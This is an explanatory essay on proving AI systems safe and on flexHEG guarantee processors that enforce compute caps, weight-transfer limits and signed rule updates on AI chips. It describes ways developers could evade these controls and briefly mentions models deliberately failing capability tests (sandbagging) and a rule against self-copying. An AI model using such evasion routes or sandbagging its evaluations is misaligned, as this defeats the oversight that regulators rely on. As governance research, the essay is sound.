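Results from 2026 are considerably better, at least when models get more time and better tools. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that a hybrid verification method raised the success rate on one set of small Lean tasks from 15% to 55%. But when *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) repeated 423 of the vericoding tasks in Lean with the models' extended reasoning switched off, the best model solved only 24.6%. Newer models from American companies beat their predecessors by at most 4 percentage points. Much of the recent progress therefore seems to come from longer reasoning and search.

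AI agents, which can run the proof checker and revise their work repeatedly, do best when the program already exists. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without specialised tools proved 93 to 100 of 100 statements from software projects. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a harder collection, made up of statements about AI-written Rust programs. A prover that solves nearly all of the older tests proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements.

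Whole projects are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave agents 43 projects, each with several connected modules. One specification for a banking program requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero. The agents had to write every function and prove that the code met every specification, because a single unproved specification could hide a bug. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent.

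The software that loads an AI model and controls its access to a network is an ordinary program, though often a large one. If progress continues, AI systems may soon be able to verify carefully designed versions of it. None of these tests involved a proof about the model's weights.

### Proofs about the weights

Some researchers try to verify neural networks directly. A network consists of many small units called neurons. A common kind adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

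Consider a toy network whose input *x* lies between −1 and 1. It has two neurons:

- The first outputs *x* if *x* is positive, and otherwise 0.
- The second outputs −*x* if *x* is negative, and otherwise 0.

The network's answer is the sum of the two outputs, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 1.

A quick method works out the range of each neuron's output separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the method only shows that the sum lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The two neurons can never both be active, but this method, like the eBPF verifier, does not track how the numbers are related.

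A slower method considers the cases separately. If *x* is at least 0, the answer is *x*, and if *x* is negative, the answer is −*x*. Either way, the answer is at most 1. This proves the property, but every neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Practical verifiers combine the two methods, using ranges to rule out many cases at once. They have proved properties of experimental 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For image classifiers with millions of weights, they can sometimes prove that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights and use operations that are harder to analyse.

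Faster verifiers could handle larger models, but they would still need an exactly stated property to prove. A guarantee that small changes to an input don't affect its label doesn't show that the label is right. A 1,024 by 1,024 colour photograph is a list of about 3 million numbers, and nobody can write an exact formula for which of these lists show a dog. It is even less clear how to write a formula for which of a language model's answers are dangerous.

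### Models of the physical world

Many safety rules also require a description of the world outside the computer. To specify that a plane must not fly into buildings, an engineer might require it to stay at least 100 metres from every building in a database. To prove that the control software obeys this rule, the engineer has to make assumptions about the wind, the accuracy of the sensors and how the plane responds to its controls. The plane could still crash without breaking the formal rule if a new crane is missing from the database or somebody transmits false navigation signals. The rule also needs exceptions, such as one that lets the plane park at a terminal.

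Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this problem and list reliable sensors as an open research question. Engineers already use assumptions about how aircraft move to prove useful properties of collision-avoidance software. These proofs can expose dangerous mistakes, but they don't guarantee that two planes will never collide.

Biology is much harder to model. Proving from physical principles that a DNA sequence is harmless would mean predicting what it could do in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple bacterial cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro points out that physicists have equations that describe matter accurately under everyday conditions, but nobody can solve them for an entire human body or measure the body precisely enough to start the calculation.

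AI may speed up the search for proofs without removing these obstacles. Experts have worked on biological models for decades, so even an AI as capable as a human expert might not complete them quickly. If only a far more capable AI could complete them, the safety proof would come after the system it was meant to make safe had already been built.

Omohundro accepts that nobody can yet determine in general which DNA sequences are safe. He proposes a simpler rule for DNA synthesisers, which people can buy for a few thousand dollars without any control on what they make. The machine would make a sequence only if a government database or an expert committee had signed it as safe. This would probably be a large improvement, and it fits the original plan, because provable contracts can check signatures as well as proofs. But the proof would cover only the machine's enforcement of the signature rule.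 The safety of the DNA would still be judged centrally, so this is a form of central licensing that the machine enforces locally.

His broader reply is that people should design systems to be easy to verify, instead of verifying whatever already exists. Engineers have detailed rules for building safe bridges, for example, and an AI could prove that its design follows them. But those rules work partly because engineers want the bridge to stay up. A malicious AI could search for a bridge that satisfied every rule and still collapsed.

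Omohundro agrees that today's engineering standards are too weak against powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversary. This could work well for a computer with a few well-defined inputs. For a bridge or a city, somebody would have to describe everything an adversary might do, and the proof would not cover any attack they left out.

### Training a network before the proof

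Tegmark and Omohundro's plan still relies on neural networks to discover the methods that verified programs will use. Training a network means running it many times and adjusting its weights after each batch of examples. Nobody can extract a method from the network, or prove anything about it, until the network has learned it. If every powerful GPU required a proof that a network was safe before running it, developers could not train the networks that the plan depends on.

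Developers could instead prove that the training program keeps the network confined, whatever the network calculates, so that information about it can leave only through the process that checks its safety. This looks feasible when a model learns by predicting stored text, since it doesn't need a connection to the outside world. It is much harder when developers train a model to browse the web or work with other people's software. Confinement also slows research, because developers who fail to prove a network safe cannot freely experiment with it to find out why.

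Omohundro responds to the related worry that the AI systems writing the proofs might be untrustworthy. As with any proof-carrying code, he argues, the receiver needs only to check the proof, not to trust its author. This protects whoever uses the program, but it doesn't restrain the untrusted AI while it is running. It also assumes that some powerful GPUs will run software without a safety proof. Somebody would have to decide which laboratories could have those GPUs, which looks much like licensing.

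### Rules that a computer can check exactly

Writing a correct specification is difficult even for ordinary software. *P³* (2026) notes that AI agents sometimes meet a formal specification with an impractical program, because the specification doesn't limit the program's running time. The earlier specification for sorting has this gap, so a program could satisfy it by trying every possible order until it found the right one. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so a program that checked a billion per second could take 77 years.

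Ye and colleagues let agents challenge the specifications in their test by proving that no program could meet them. This and a similar check on the supplied programs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But a specification can be free of contradictions and still describe something nobody wants, and a proof checker cannot detect that.

For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain in charge of specifications, with help from AI. An AI could translate an English sentence such as "do not fly into buildings" into formal logic. Someone would then have to confirm that the translation means the same thing, which could be difficult if it filled hundreds of pages.

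Some properties are much easier to specify:

| Property | What the computer checks | A danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads and writes only in its own area of memory | It can still produce instructions for making a weapon |
| Access limits | The program uses only permitted functions, none of which opens a network connection | Its owner can copy the output by hand |
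| Code identity | The hash of the program or weights is on an approved list | The approved model may have an undiscovered flaw |

Memory safety and access limits may need a proof or a restricted environment, while code identity needs only a hash and a trusted list. A limit on computation can also be exact. Omohundro adds that programs should not expose private information or run forever, and he thinks broad rules can prevent the worst outcomes. Such rules could make computers harder to break into, which would help protect dangerous models from theft. They would do less to stop someone who already has a model from getting harmful advice from it, since the answer comes out through a permitted channel.

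Exact rules can only partly capture some of Russell's proposed red lines. For example, the rule that an AI must not copy itself can be partly restated as an access limit, because a chip could prevent the model from reading its own weights and sending them elsewhere.

Proving that an AI will follow the rule against breaking into other computers is harder. An apparently normal series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, so a proof would have to cover flaws in every computer the AI could reach. Cutting off all network access would solve this, but the AI would then be useless for many jobs.

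The rule against advising terrorists on biological weapons is even harder. The same paragraph about growing a virus might help one reader develop a vaccine and another build a weapon, and the chip cannot determine a reader's intent any better than a developer's.

A developer could train a second network to recognise dangerous answers, then prove that the software never releases an answer the classifier flags. The proof would be fairly easy, because the software only has to run the classifier before showing the user anything. But "dangerous" would then mean whatever the classifier had learned to flag, including its mistakes, and an attacker would look for harmful answers it missed. Someone would still have to decide whether the classifier was good enough, and replace it when it wasn't.

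## A second processor that enforces rules on an AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a design for enforcing rules that a computer can check easily. For example, a computer can count how much computation went into a model far more easily than it can judge whether the model's answers are dangerous. Each AI accelerator shares a sealed casing with a guarantee processor, a separate, auditable processor that monitors the accelerator and can block operations that break a rule. The machine-readable rules, together called the ruleset, don't require anyone to prove that a model is safe in general. They might only cap the FLOP used in a training run or restrict which other chips can receive a model's weights.

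### A chip that reports to nobody

The idea came from David Dalrymple, then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes his original idea. The chip would check everything itself, against rules that several countries had agreed on. Its software would have no bugs, and nobody would be able to tamper with it. The chip would send no information to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), presents this as a way to do without chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections.

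Every owner would face the same rules under Dalrymple's scheme, so a regulator could not easily single anyone out, whereas the issuer of an operating licence could.

Dalrymple also wanted owners to be able to trust the device. In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, Dalrymple (2025) contrasted it with the Intel Management Engine, a closed processor inside many Intel chips, and required that a flexHEG device not help anyone violate its owner's confidentiality. He cited HACMS, an American military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs. He divided the remaining work into six problems and acknowledged that some were not fully solved.

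By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that the first versions probably could not work this way. Some rules depend on facts a chip cannot observe, such as its user's intentions, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic check. An authority that cares about such intentions or properties will need some information from the chip's owner.

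The vision also required nearly flawless checks, updates and casings, and nobody could justify that much trust in a technology that few people had used. Inspectors would therefore have to visit occasionally, and to do so they would need a list of who owns the chips and where they are. Governments might also see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty.

The 2025 design gives owners a choice between enforcement and verification. With verification, the owner uses the guarantee processor to prove a claim to somebody else, for example that training a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the processor blocks nothing. This extends attestation from the software a machine is running to the work it has done. An owner can also make a binding commitment, a rule that even the owner cannot remove for a fixed period. Petrie and colleagues think that a chip set up only for verification,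 and perhaps binding commitments, may come closest to the spirit of the original vision, because nobody could force new rules onto it.

In practice, the choice may not be voluntary. A government could require the reports by law, or another party could demand them, as the bank in Schoen's example demands an attestation. Like attestation, verification can reveal a violation but not stop it.

### Between the accelerator and everything else

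In the strongest version of the design, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls a component in this position an interlock. To stop a forbidden job, the interlock withholds the next instruction or piece of data. This does no damage, and the accelerator can start a permitted job straight away. The secure enclosure around both chips is meant to keep the owner from connecting a cable that bypasses the interlock.

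A manufacturer could build the same checks into the accelerator, but accelerator designs are complicated and usually secret. The design of a small, separate processor could be public, and outsiders could compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips.

The guarantee processor can use the instructions for the accelerator's next calculations, the model's weights in the accelerator's memory, and the number of operations that built-in counters record. This information could be false if the accelerator itself supplies it, so the guarantee processor can compare it with power consumption, which an owner cannot easily fake without altering the hardware.

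Traffic between accelerators is especially informative about large training runs. Each chip on its own appears to be multiplying ordinary matrices, and only the traffic shows that thousands of chips are working on the same model.

The guarantee processor can also repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the results. *Technical Options* suggests giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator. Suppose it rechecks one operation in 192, and the owner has falsified 1,000 operations. The chance that the sample misses all of them is

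(191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 1 in 185.

A single false report would usually escape, but hiding a large training run would take a great many of them.

In theory, a developer could prove such claims without special hardware by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation happened as claimed and reveals nothing else about it. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a paper from the American think tank IFP, calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and says software-only monitoring is easy to tamper with.

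### Receipts for computation

The accelerators in a training run constantly exchange intermediate results, so a cap on the whole run would fail if each guarantee processor counted only the work of its own chip. The processors therefore attach a receipt to every result they send:

1. The developer declares which chips will send data to which others. The guarantee processors use one another's public keys to exchange encryption keys, so that outsiders can neither read the traffic nor change it unnoticed.
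2. When chip A finishes a calculation, its guarantee processor makes a receipt that identifies the result and lists the computation behind it. It signs the receipt and sends it to chip B along with the result.
3. Chip B's guarantee processor checks that the receipt is genuine and adds the contents to its own record.
4. Before it permits an operation that uses these results, it adds the cost of the operation to the computation already behind them. If the total would exceed the cap, it refuses.

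Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer wants to combine three results. Their receipts show 3 × 10²⁴, 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total is

(3 + 4 + 2) × 10²⁴ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Combining them takes very little computation, so the guarantee processor allows it. The developer then tries to train the combined model for another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The processor blocks this job because it would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the cap. A job half that size would just fit within it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a ruleset could also let trusted developers exceed the usual cap if they held a licence, but an authority would then have to decide whom to trust.

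The guarantee processors can enforce the cap without showing the receipts to anyone outside. If a regulator asks for evidence, the processors can merge the three receipts into one that gives the total, then reduce it to a signed statement that the model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The statement does not reveal how the developer divided the work.

### Counting each operation once

Chips often send results back and forth, so a simple running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back with a receipt for 3,000. If A's processor added the 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations, although the chips had performed only 3,000.

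To prevent this, each receipt lists its sources separately. When two receipts name the same source, the guarantee processor keeps the higher figure for that source instead of adding the two. A's 2,000 operations and B's 1,000 are then each counted once, and the total is correct.

This can determine whether a job may run. In the example with the cap, suppose the second and third results both built on the same earlier work. The table gives computation in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, and each source is a group of chips.

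| Source | First receipt | Second receipt | Third receipt | Merged record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| Group Q | – | 3 | – | 3 |
| Group R | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Group S | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Group S did its work once but appears on two receipts, so the correct total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A further job of 2 × 10²⁴ would reach the cap without exceeding it. A processor that added the three totals would wrongly refuse the job.

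The lists remain manageable even in very large clusters. *Technical Options* estimates that a record with a million separate sources would take about 30 megabytes, while accelerators typically exchange gigabytes of data.

The receipt is sent before the data, so it might not count further work the chip does that changes the data before all of it has left. The sending processor can add an allowance for this work to the receipt and interrupt the transfer if the chip exceeds it.

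### Computation disguised as data

A developer could try to escape the cap by restarting the count. The chips in this scheme begin each job with empty memories and a count of zero. After training a model for 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer could save the weights, switch off the chips, and reload the weights labeled as ordinary training data.

The guarantee processor cannot determine where outside data came from, but it can record the data's size and hash. The ruleset could then require a signed statement from an auditor who has inspected the data and judged that it was produced by people rather than by an earlier training run.

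A compulsory delay avoids that judgement. The developer would publish the hash of the data, perhaps on a public blockchain, and the chip would accept the data only after a set time. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a delay of three months, anyone who wanted to reach 10²⁷ by restarting would need ten runs and would wait more than two years in total between them. The delay would also hold up honest developers who wanted to train on recent data. Small amounts of data could enter immediately, as long as the processor kept a running total.

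Receipts can also show that a developer has not trained a forbidden model. The 10,000 accelerators in the licensing example can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Suppose the developer's receipts show that 2 × 10²⁵ of these went to answering customers' questions, and the guarantee processors confirm that the chips were idle for long enough to have performed another 5 × 10²⁴. That leaves 10²⁴ operations unexplained, a tenth of what a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need. Without such evidence, a company could use a whole data centre for training while claiming that most of it was serving customers.

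### Choosing the hardware

A guarantee processor doesn't have to be a new chip, because accelerators and the computers around them already contain several small processors that could do some of its work. The table compares the main options, based largely on *Technical Options*, which describes the hardware as of April 2025.

| Where the check runs | Access | Security | Development effort |
|---|---|---|---|
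| Software on the computer that controls the accelerators | The programs and data it loads | Weak against physical attacks, and the owner can run other software instead | Lowest, since companies are already building tools that record training |
| Existing processors on the accelerator chip | Potentially everything in the chip | Hard to tamper with, but outsiders cannot easily audit a secret design | A firmware update, which needs the manufacturer's help |
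| Network controller | Traffic to the wider network, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Good, because data has to pass through it | Moderate, since another company can supply the part |
| Server management module | Power use, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Weaker, because it is off the main data path and an attacker can more easily feed it false readings | Low, since it is easy to replace and matters less for performance |
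| Processor built into the memory | Weights and other working data | Good, because this memory is hard to make and leading accelerators need it | High, since current memory has little or no programmable computing power |
| New processor built into the accelerator | Best | Best | Highest, since it needs a new generation of chips |

Nvidia's accelerators reportedly contain 10 to 40 small programmable processors each, and some can access the whole chip, including its memory. Updating their firmware might be the quickest way to enforce a rule within one country. This would work less well for a treaty, because a rival government would have to trust a secret design from an American company.

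*Technical Options* recommends the network controller, which connects accelerators to the rest of a data centre, for projects that cannot count on the chip designer's help. Amazon already installs its own controllers in racks of Nvidia accelerators, so a company other than the chip designer can evidently replace the part. Large cloud companies might still resist because they have built their own systems for managing and encrypting network traffic.

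Some traffic also bypasses the network controller. In Nvidia's racks of 72 accelerators, the chips exchange data over separate, faster links, so a guarantee processor in the network controller would have to read the accelerators' memory to follow that work. This may not matter much yet for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, since 72 accelerators at 10¹⁵ operations per second would need more than four years to reach it. But newer chips are several times as fast, and the unseen traffic already matters for rules about smaller jobs.

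Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes placing a small open-source chip beneath the accelerator's memory stacks instead. The chip could directly observe weights and instructions as they move in and out of memory, and check random parts of the work.

A processor built into the accelerator gives the best access but would take the longest to make a difference. *Technical Options* estimates that designers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading chips. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to figures from Epoch AI, a research institute. The total is roughly four to eight years from when manufacturers begin.

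### Prototypes and money

The early memo suggested that a well-organised effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Work on a proof of concept had begun by August 2024, when Petrie and colleagues published their interim report. It used ordinary components and open-source software and was meant to cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. It was a starting point for other researchers and did not try to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, another prototype used detailed measurements of power use. These measurements cannot support rules as complicated as those that need access to the accelerator's data.

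As of late 2026, no public prototype appears to combine an interlock, a secure enclosure and automatic checks across many accelerators. *Technical Options* called for the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, so that companies could install it in the data centres they plan to build before 2030. The 2027 target now looks unrealistic for anything beyond software or firmware.

ARIA commissioned the 2025 reports, but building the system would require a much larger budget. *Technical Options* outlines a project costing $10 million to $100 million. Its estimates for the separate parts add up to 50 to 90 person-years, or somewhat more, excluding the work of combining them into a working system. Deployment might be possible within two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing data centres.

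Petrie and colleagues expected customers to pay for much of the technology for other reasons. Companies want to protect their models from theft, and American export rules issued in January 2025 would have required strict security in many foreign data centres. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind them. The Chip Security Act might create some new demand, but a manufacturer could meet its requirements with much simpler hardware.

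### Rules that need more than a count

A compute cap is comparatively easy to enforce because the guarantee processor needs only a short list of numbers. For most other rules, it has to determine which calculations the accelerators performed.

A developer could give an auditor detailed logs and snapshots of the accelerators' memory, and the auditor would check that the calculations lead from one snapshot to the next. This is thorough but slow, and it exposes the developer's trade secrets. Software on the device could instead try to detect forbidden work from patterns in power use and network traffic. This method would reveal nothing to outsiders, but it would sometimes flag innocent jobs, and an owner could keep altering a forbidden job until it passed. Developers could also be restricted to approved programming tools that lack the forbidden functions, but researchers could then do only what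 those tools allowed.

In the design that *Technical Options* considers most promising, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, while the guarantee processor checks a sample and keeps a log. The log records what the program has already done, so nobody has to predict its behaviour. But it grows quickly. If each accelerator adds 10 kilobytes per second, a cluster of 100,000 adds a gigabyte every second, so the guarantee processors would have to jointly summarise their logs as they ran. The summary for a compute cap is the list of sources and totals, but nobody has yet worked out what it should contain for a rule about training methods.

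The log could show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. This would be more useful if researchers knew which training methods make models dangerous.

Receipts can include hashes of the training data, which let a developer prove to an auditor which files a model was trained on. It is harder to show that a model was never trained on a certain kind of information, such as methods for making viruses more contagious. The simplest solution is to allow only datasets that someone has already inspected, which again relies on human judgement.

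A ruleset could make the accelerators test a model at regular intervals during training, and stop training it if the developer skipped a test or the model became too capable. The guarantee processor could hide the model's weights from the people who wrote the test and the test questions from the developer. According to Petrie and colleagues, a prototype of this kind of private test runs on existing confidential-computing hardware.

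Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail them deliberately, but Petrie and colleagues still regard such cheating as a very difficult unsolved problem. Somebody also has to write the test and choose the score at which training must stop. The chip applies that score equally to every developer, but it cannot check whether the score is sensible.

### Where a model's weights may go

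A guarantee processor could encrypt a model's weights with the public key of one receiving chip before the weights left its enclosure. People could still copy the encrypted file, but only that chip could decrypt it, and the decrypted weights would stay inside the chip's enclosure.

The sender could also require the receiving chip to apply certain safeguards, such as a filter on the model's answers. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. A typical rule might forbid sending a model's weights to any device without a guarantee processor if training the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The receipt that accompanies the weights shows whether the rule applies.

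Unlike a compute cap, controlled deployment also affects small users, because the restrictions apply wherever the weights are run. A hospital could run a powerful model on its own computer to keep its patients' data private, and the developer could be confident that nobody there would remove the safeguards.

The arrangement might also help rival states. A country with a leading model could give another country permanent access to it without letting that country copy or change it. Governments could use receipts to show that they had sent their civilian models only to known civilian data centres.

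Controlled deployment does not cover models that developers have already published or that they train on chips without a guarantee processor. It also depends heavily on the enclosure, because a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model's weights, which will then run anywhere. To get around a compute cap, by contrast, an attacker has to unlock thousands of accelerators. The rule would also end open-weight publication in its present form for models above the threshold. Independent researchers could use such a model but could examine or fine-tune it only as far as the ruleset allowed.

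### What the guarantee processor cannot observe

A guarantee processor is no better than the earlier checks at detecting a user's intent. A search for flaws in a computer system produces the same receipts whether the user plans to fix the flaws or use them to break in.

The guarantee processor also cannot track a result once it leaves the protected chips. If the rules let a developer export unencrypted weights, someone can train them further on ordinary hardware or merge them with other models. Petrie and colleagues think this is unlikely to add more capability than a tenfold increase in training computation would. Regulators could therefore set the limit for unencrypted exports well below the level that worries them. If they were concerned about models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, they might require encryption above 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower limit would also cover many more harmless models.

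A developer can also stay under the cap by dividing a system into parts and training them separately. Some AI models, called mixtures of experts, contain several networks that specialise in different inputs, and a small router sends each input to the most suitable ones. Developers normally train the experts together, and the chips exchange data during training, so the receipts would link all the work. If a developer instead trains ten experts in isolation, with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, no data passes between them and no receipt connects them. Each expert is below the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the complete system used 9 × 10²⁵.

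The cap would still have some effect, because a collection of smaller experts probably performs worse than a single system trained with the same total computation. The chips could also require proof that each question came directly from a human user, which would make it harder to pass questions secretly from one network to another. But this requirement would interfere with many legitimate programs that send questions to a model automatically.

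Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers could report basic facts about each training run to a regulator, including what the model is for. Ten similar runs at the same time would then look suspicious. But to use this evidence, the regulator would need to know who was training which models, and the original design was meant to make that unnecessary.

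## Who can change the rules

A guarantee processor can apply its ruleset without anyone's approval, but the ruleset will need to change as developers invent new training methods, testers find mistakes, and governments revise their views of what is dangerous. Whoever can issue a new ruleset has power over every chip that accepts it. A licensing official can stop one company's computers, but an update that lowered a compute cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁰ FLOP would end serious training on all those chips.

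A chip checks an update's signatures before accepting it, much as a phone does. The people whose public keys are in the chip therefore control the rules.

### Four ways to control updates

| Arrangement | Who can change the rules | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed at manufacture | Nobody, once the chip is sold | Nobody can take control of them | Mistakes and outdated limits are permanent |
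| One update key | The key holder | Quick corrections | One theft, bribe or court order can change every chip |
| Quorum signature | A set number of key holders acting together | No single holder can impose a rule | A few holders can block a necessary change |
| Binding commitments | Each owner, when the current commitment ends | Owners choose their own rules | Owners who refuse to commit are free to do anything |

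Rules fixed in hardware can become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If that continued for five years, it would grow about 1,000-fold, and a cap on computation that once affected only the largest developers might block routine work. The cap could also become too loose, because better algorithms let developers build the same model with less computation. In either case, nobody could correct the cap on chips already in use.

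A single update key solves this problem, and most consumer devices use one. But a government could order the manufacturer to sign a rule that favoured its own companies, and the chips would accept it.

With a quorum signature, the chip hashes the proposed update, counts the valid signatures from different key holders on its list, and installs the update if there are enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that small changes, such as adjusting a number within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system. An update can also change the list of key holders, so if any five of seven signatures are enough, five holders could remove the other two. Requiring all seven signatures would prevent that, but each holder could then block its own removal indefinitely.

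With binding commitments, the chip's owner chooses the rule and can prove to others that the commitment is in force. Two rival states might each bind their chips for a year and agree to renew at least three months before the year ends. If one had not renewed by the ninth month, the other would have three months to respond while both were still bound. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the states could take turns binding some of their chips, so that neither has to commit all of its chips first.

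Even this arrangement needs someone to sign the firmware, because otherwise an owner could install a version that ignores the commitment. But if owners can decline updates, the signer cannot force a new rule on them.

### What a quorum protects against

A simple calculation shows the advantage of several keys. Suppose there are seven key holders and an update needs five signatures. Each holder has a 10% chance of falling under an attacker's control, and what happens to one has no effect on the others. These figures are only illustrative. The attacker needs at least five holders, and the chance of getting exactly five is

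21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² ≈ 0.00017,

because there are 21 ways to choose five holders from seven. Adding the chances of getting six or seven brings the total to about 0.02%, compared with 10% for a single key.

The same requirement makes necessary changes harder. If each holder has a 20% chance of refusing to sign an update, the update will fail about 15% of the time because at least three holders will refuse. The table gives the results for other numbers of signatures.

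| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker can impose a rule | Chance that refusals block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 79% |

These results depend heavily on the holders being independent. Suppose five of the seven are governments in one alliance and always follow its leader. An attacker who controls the leader then has a quorum, so the chances return to 10% and 20%, as with a single key. A shared technical weakness can have a similar effect. If there is a 5% chance that one flaw exposes all seven keys, the chance of an attacker imposing a rule is at least 5%, nearly 300 times the figure for independent holders.

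The choice of holders therefore matters more than their number. Using seven agencies of one government adds little protection. Seven rival governments are hard to capture together, but they may rarely agree.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect major states to insist on a veto. A state without one could be outvoted by rivals on a rule that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly by that state. Their basic design therefore requires signatures from every member of a small group of major states or blocs, and smaller states could share one signature. The drawback is that even the member least worried about a danger must consent to a new restriction. Adding members makes abuse less likely but slows agreement, which is a serious problem in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

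### Updates that owners cannot refuse

Owners can safely choose when to update if they use the guarantee processor only to prove claims to others, because each signed statement identifies the ruleset behind it. If the processor is meant to enforce new restrictions, owners who dislike them could keep the old ruleset. A state could also delay its update until its rivals had installed theirs, and for a while only its chips could break the new rule.

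Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest forced updates, for example every three months. Each version of the ruleset expires on a set date, and the guarantee processor then blocks the accelerator unless the owner has installed a newer version. Aarne and Petrie would start with shorter periods, perhaps a month, so that engineers could correct early mistakes quickly. *Technical Options* describes another method, in which the chip needs a periodic licence that specifies the oldest ruleset the chip may use. An isolated data centre could receive these licences through a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out.

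Forced updates turn the power to change the rules into a power to stop the chips. If key holders cannot agree on a new version, the old one expires and every chip locks. In the example with seven holders, each update has a 15% chance of failing. With four updates a year, and assuming that each vote is independent of the last, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.852⁴ ≈ 47%.

An expiring ruleset can then work like an operating licence for the whole world. It usually cannot single out one company as an ordinary licence can, but three of the seven holders could threaten a shutdown to get something else they wanted. An update could also require individual licences, which would let the authorities single out companies too.

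Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of key holders extend the current ruleset. In the example, an extension that needed four of the seven signatures would fail about 3% of the time. An extension that needed only one would fail only if all seven holders refused, which would happen about once in 78,000 attempts.

But an extension that is too easy to obtain creates a loophole. A government could publicly sign a stricter ruleset and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that the stricter version existed. Inspectors could have each chip attest to its version, but the government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping the signing keys inside guarantee processors that number every signature and cannot approve two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to future research.

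Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. If advanced AI endangers everyone, its development should arguably require the consent of all the main parties. A country that had fallen behind could use its veto to demand slower progress or access to the leader's technology. Such a veto would be hard to defend if it also shut down hospitals' computers, so they suggest applying it only to chips used for research and development.

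On expiry, a chip could fall back on a more limited set of permitted activities rather than shut down completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that halting a whole chip is often too drastic because it also interrupts unrelated work.

### A baseline that nobody can remove

A baseline ruleset is a simple set of permissions that the chip keeps even when its current ruleset or licence expires. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Petrie and colleagues propose two kinds of permission:

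- **Small clusters:** The chip may run anything if it belongs to a small group of accelerators with only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection keeps owners from joining many small groups into a large one.
- **Pre-approved workloads:** The chip may always run certain programs and models that an authority has signed as safe, including scientific simulations.

Suppose the baseline allows clusters of 64 accelerators, each performing 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Such a cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so it could not easily be used for frontier training, but it could run many existing models and train small ones. If the key holders failed to agree on an update, a hospital using an approved model would lose nothing, while a company training a frontier model would have to stop.

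The baseline would therefore weaken any threat to let the ruleset expire. It could also make majority voting more acceptable, since a state that disliked a new ruleset could let its chips fall back on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept the baseline for long, because it would have to give up frontier research.

The permissions protect owners only because nobody can withdraw them, which also makes mistakes permanent. If the chip turned out to count its neighbours incorrectly, an owner could refuse the correction and use the flaw to build a large cluster. Better algorithms might also make 64 accelerators more dangerous than anyone expected. Setting the limit very low would reduce these risks but leave owners with little protection.

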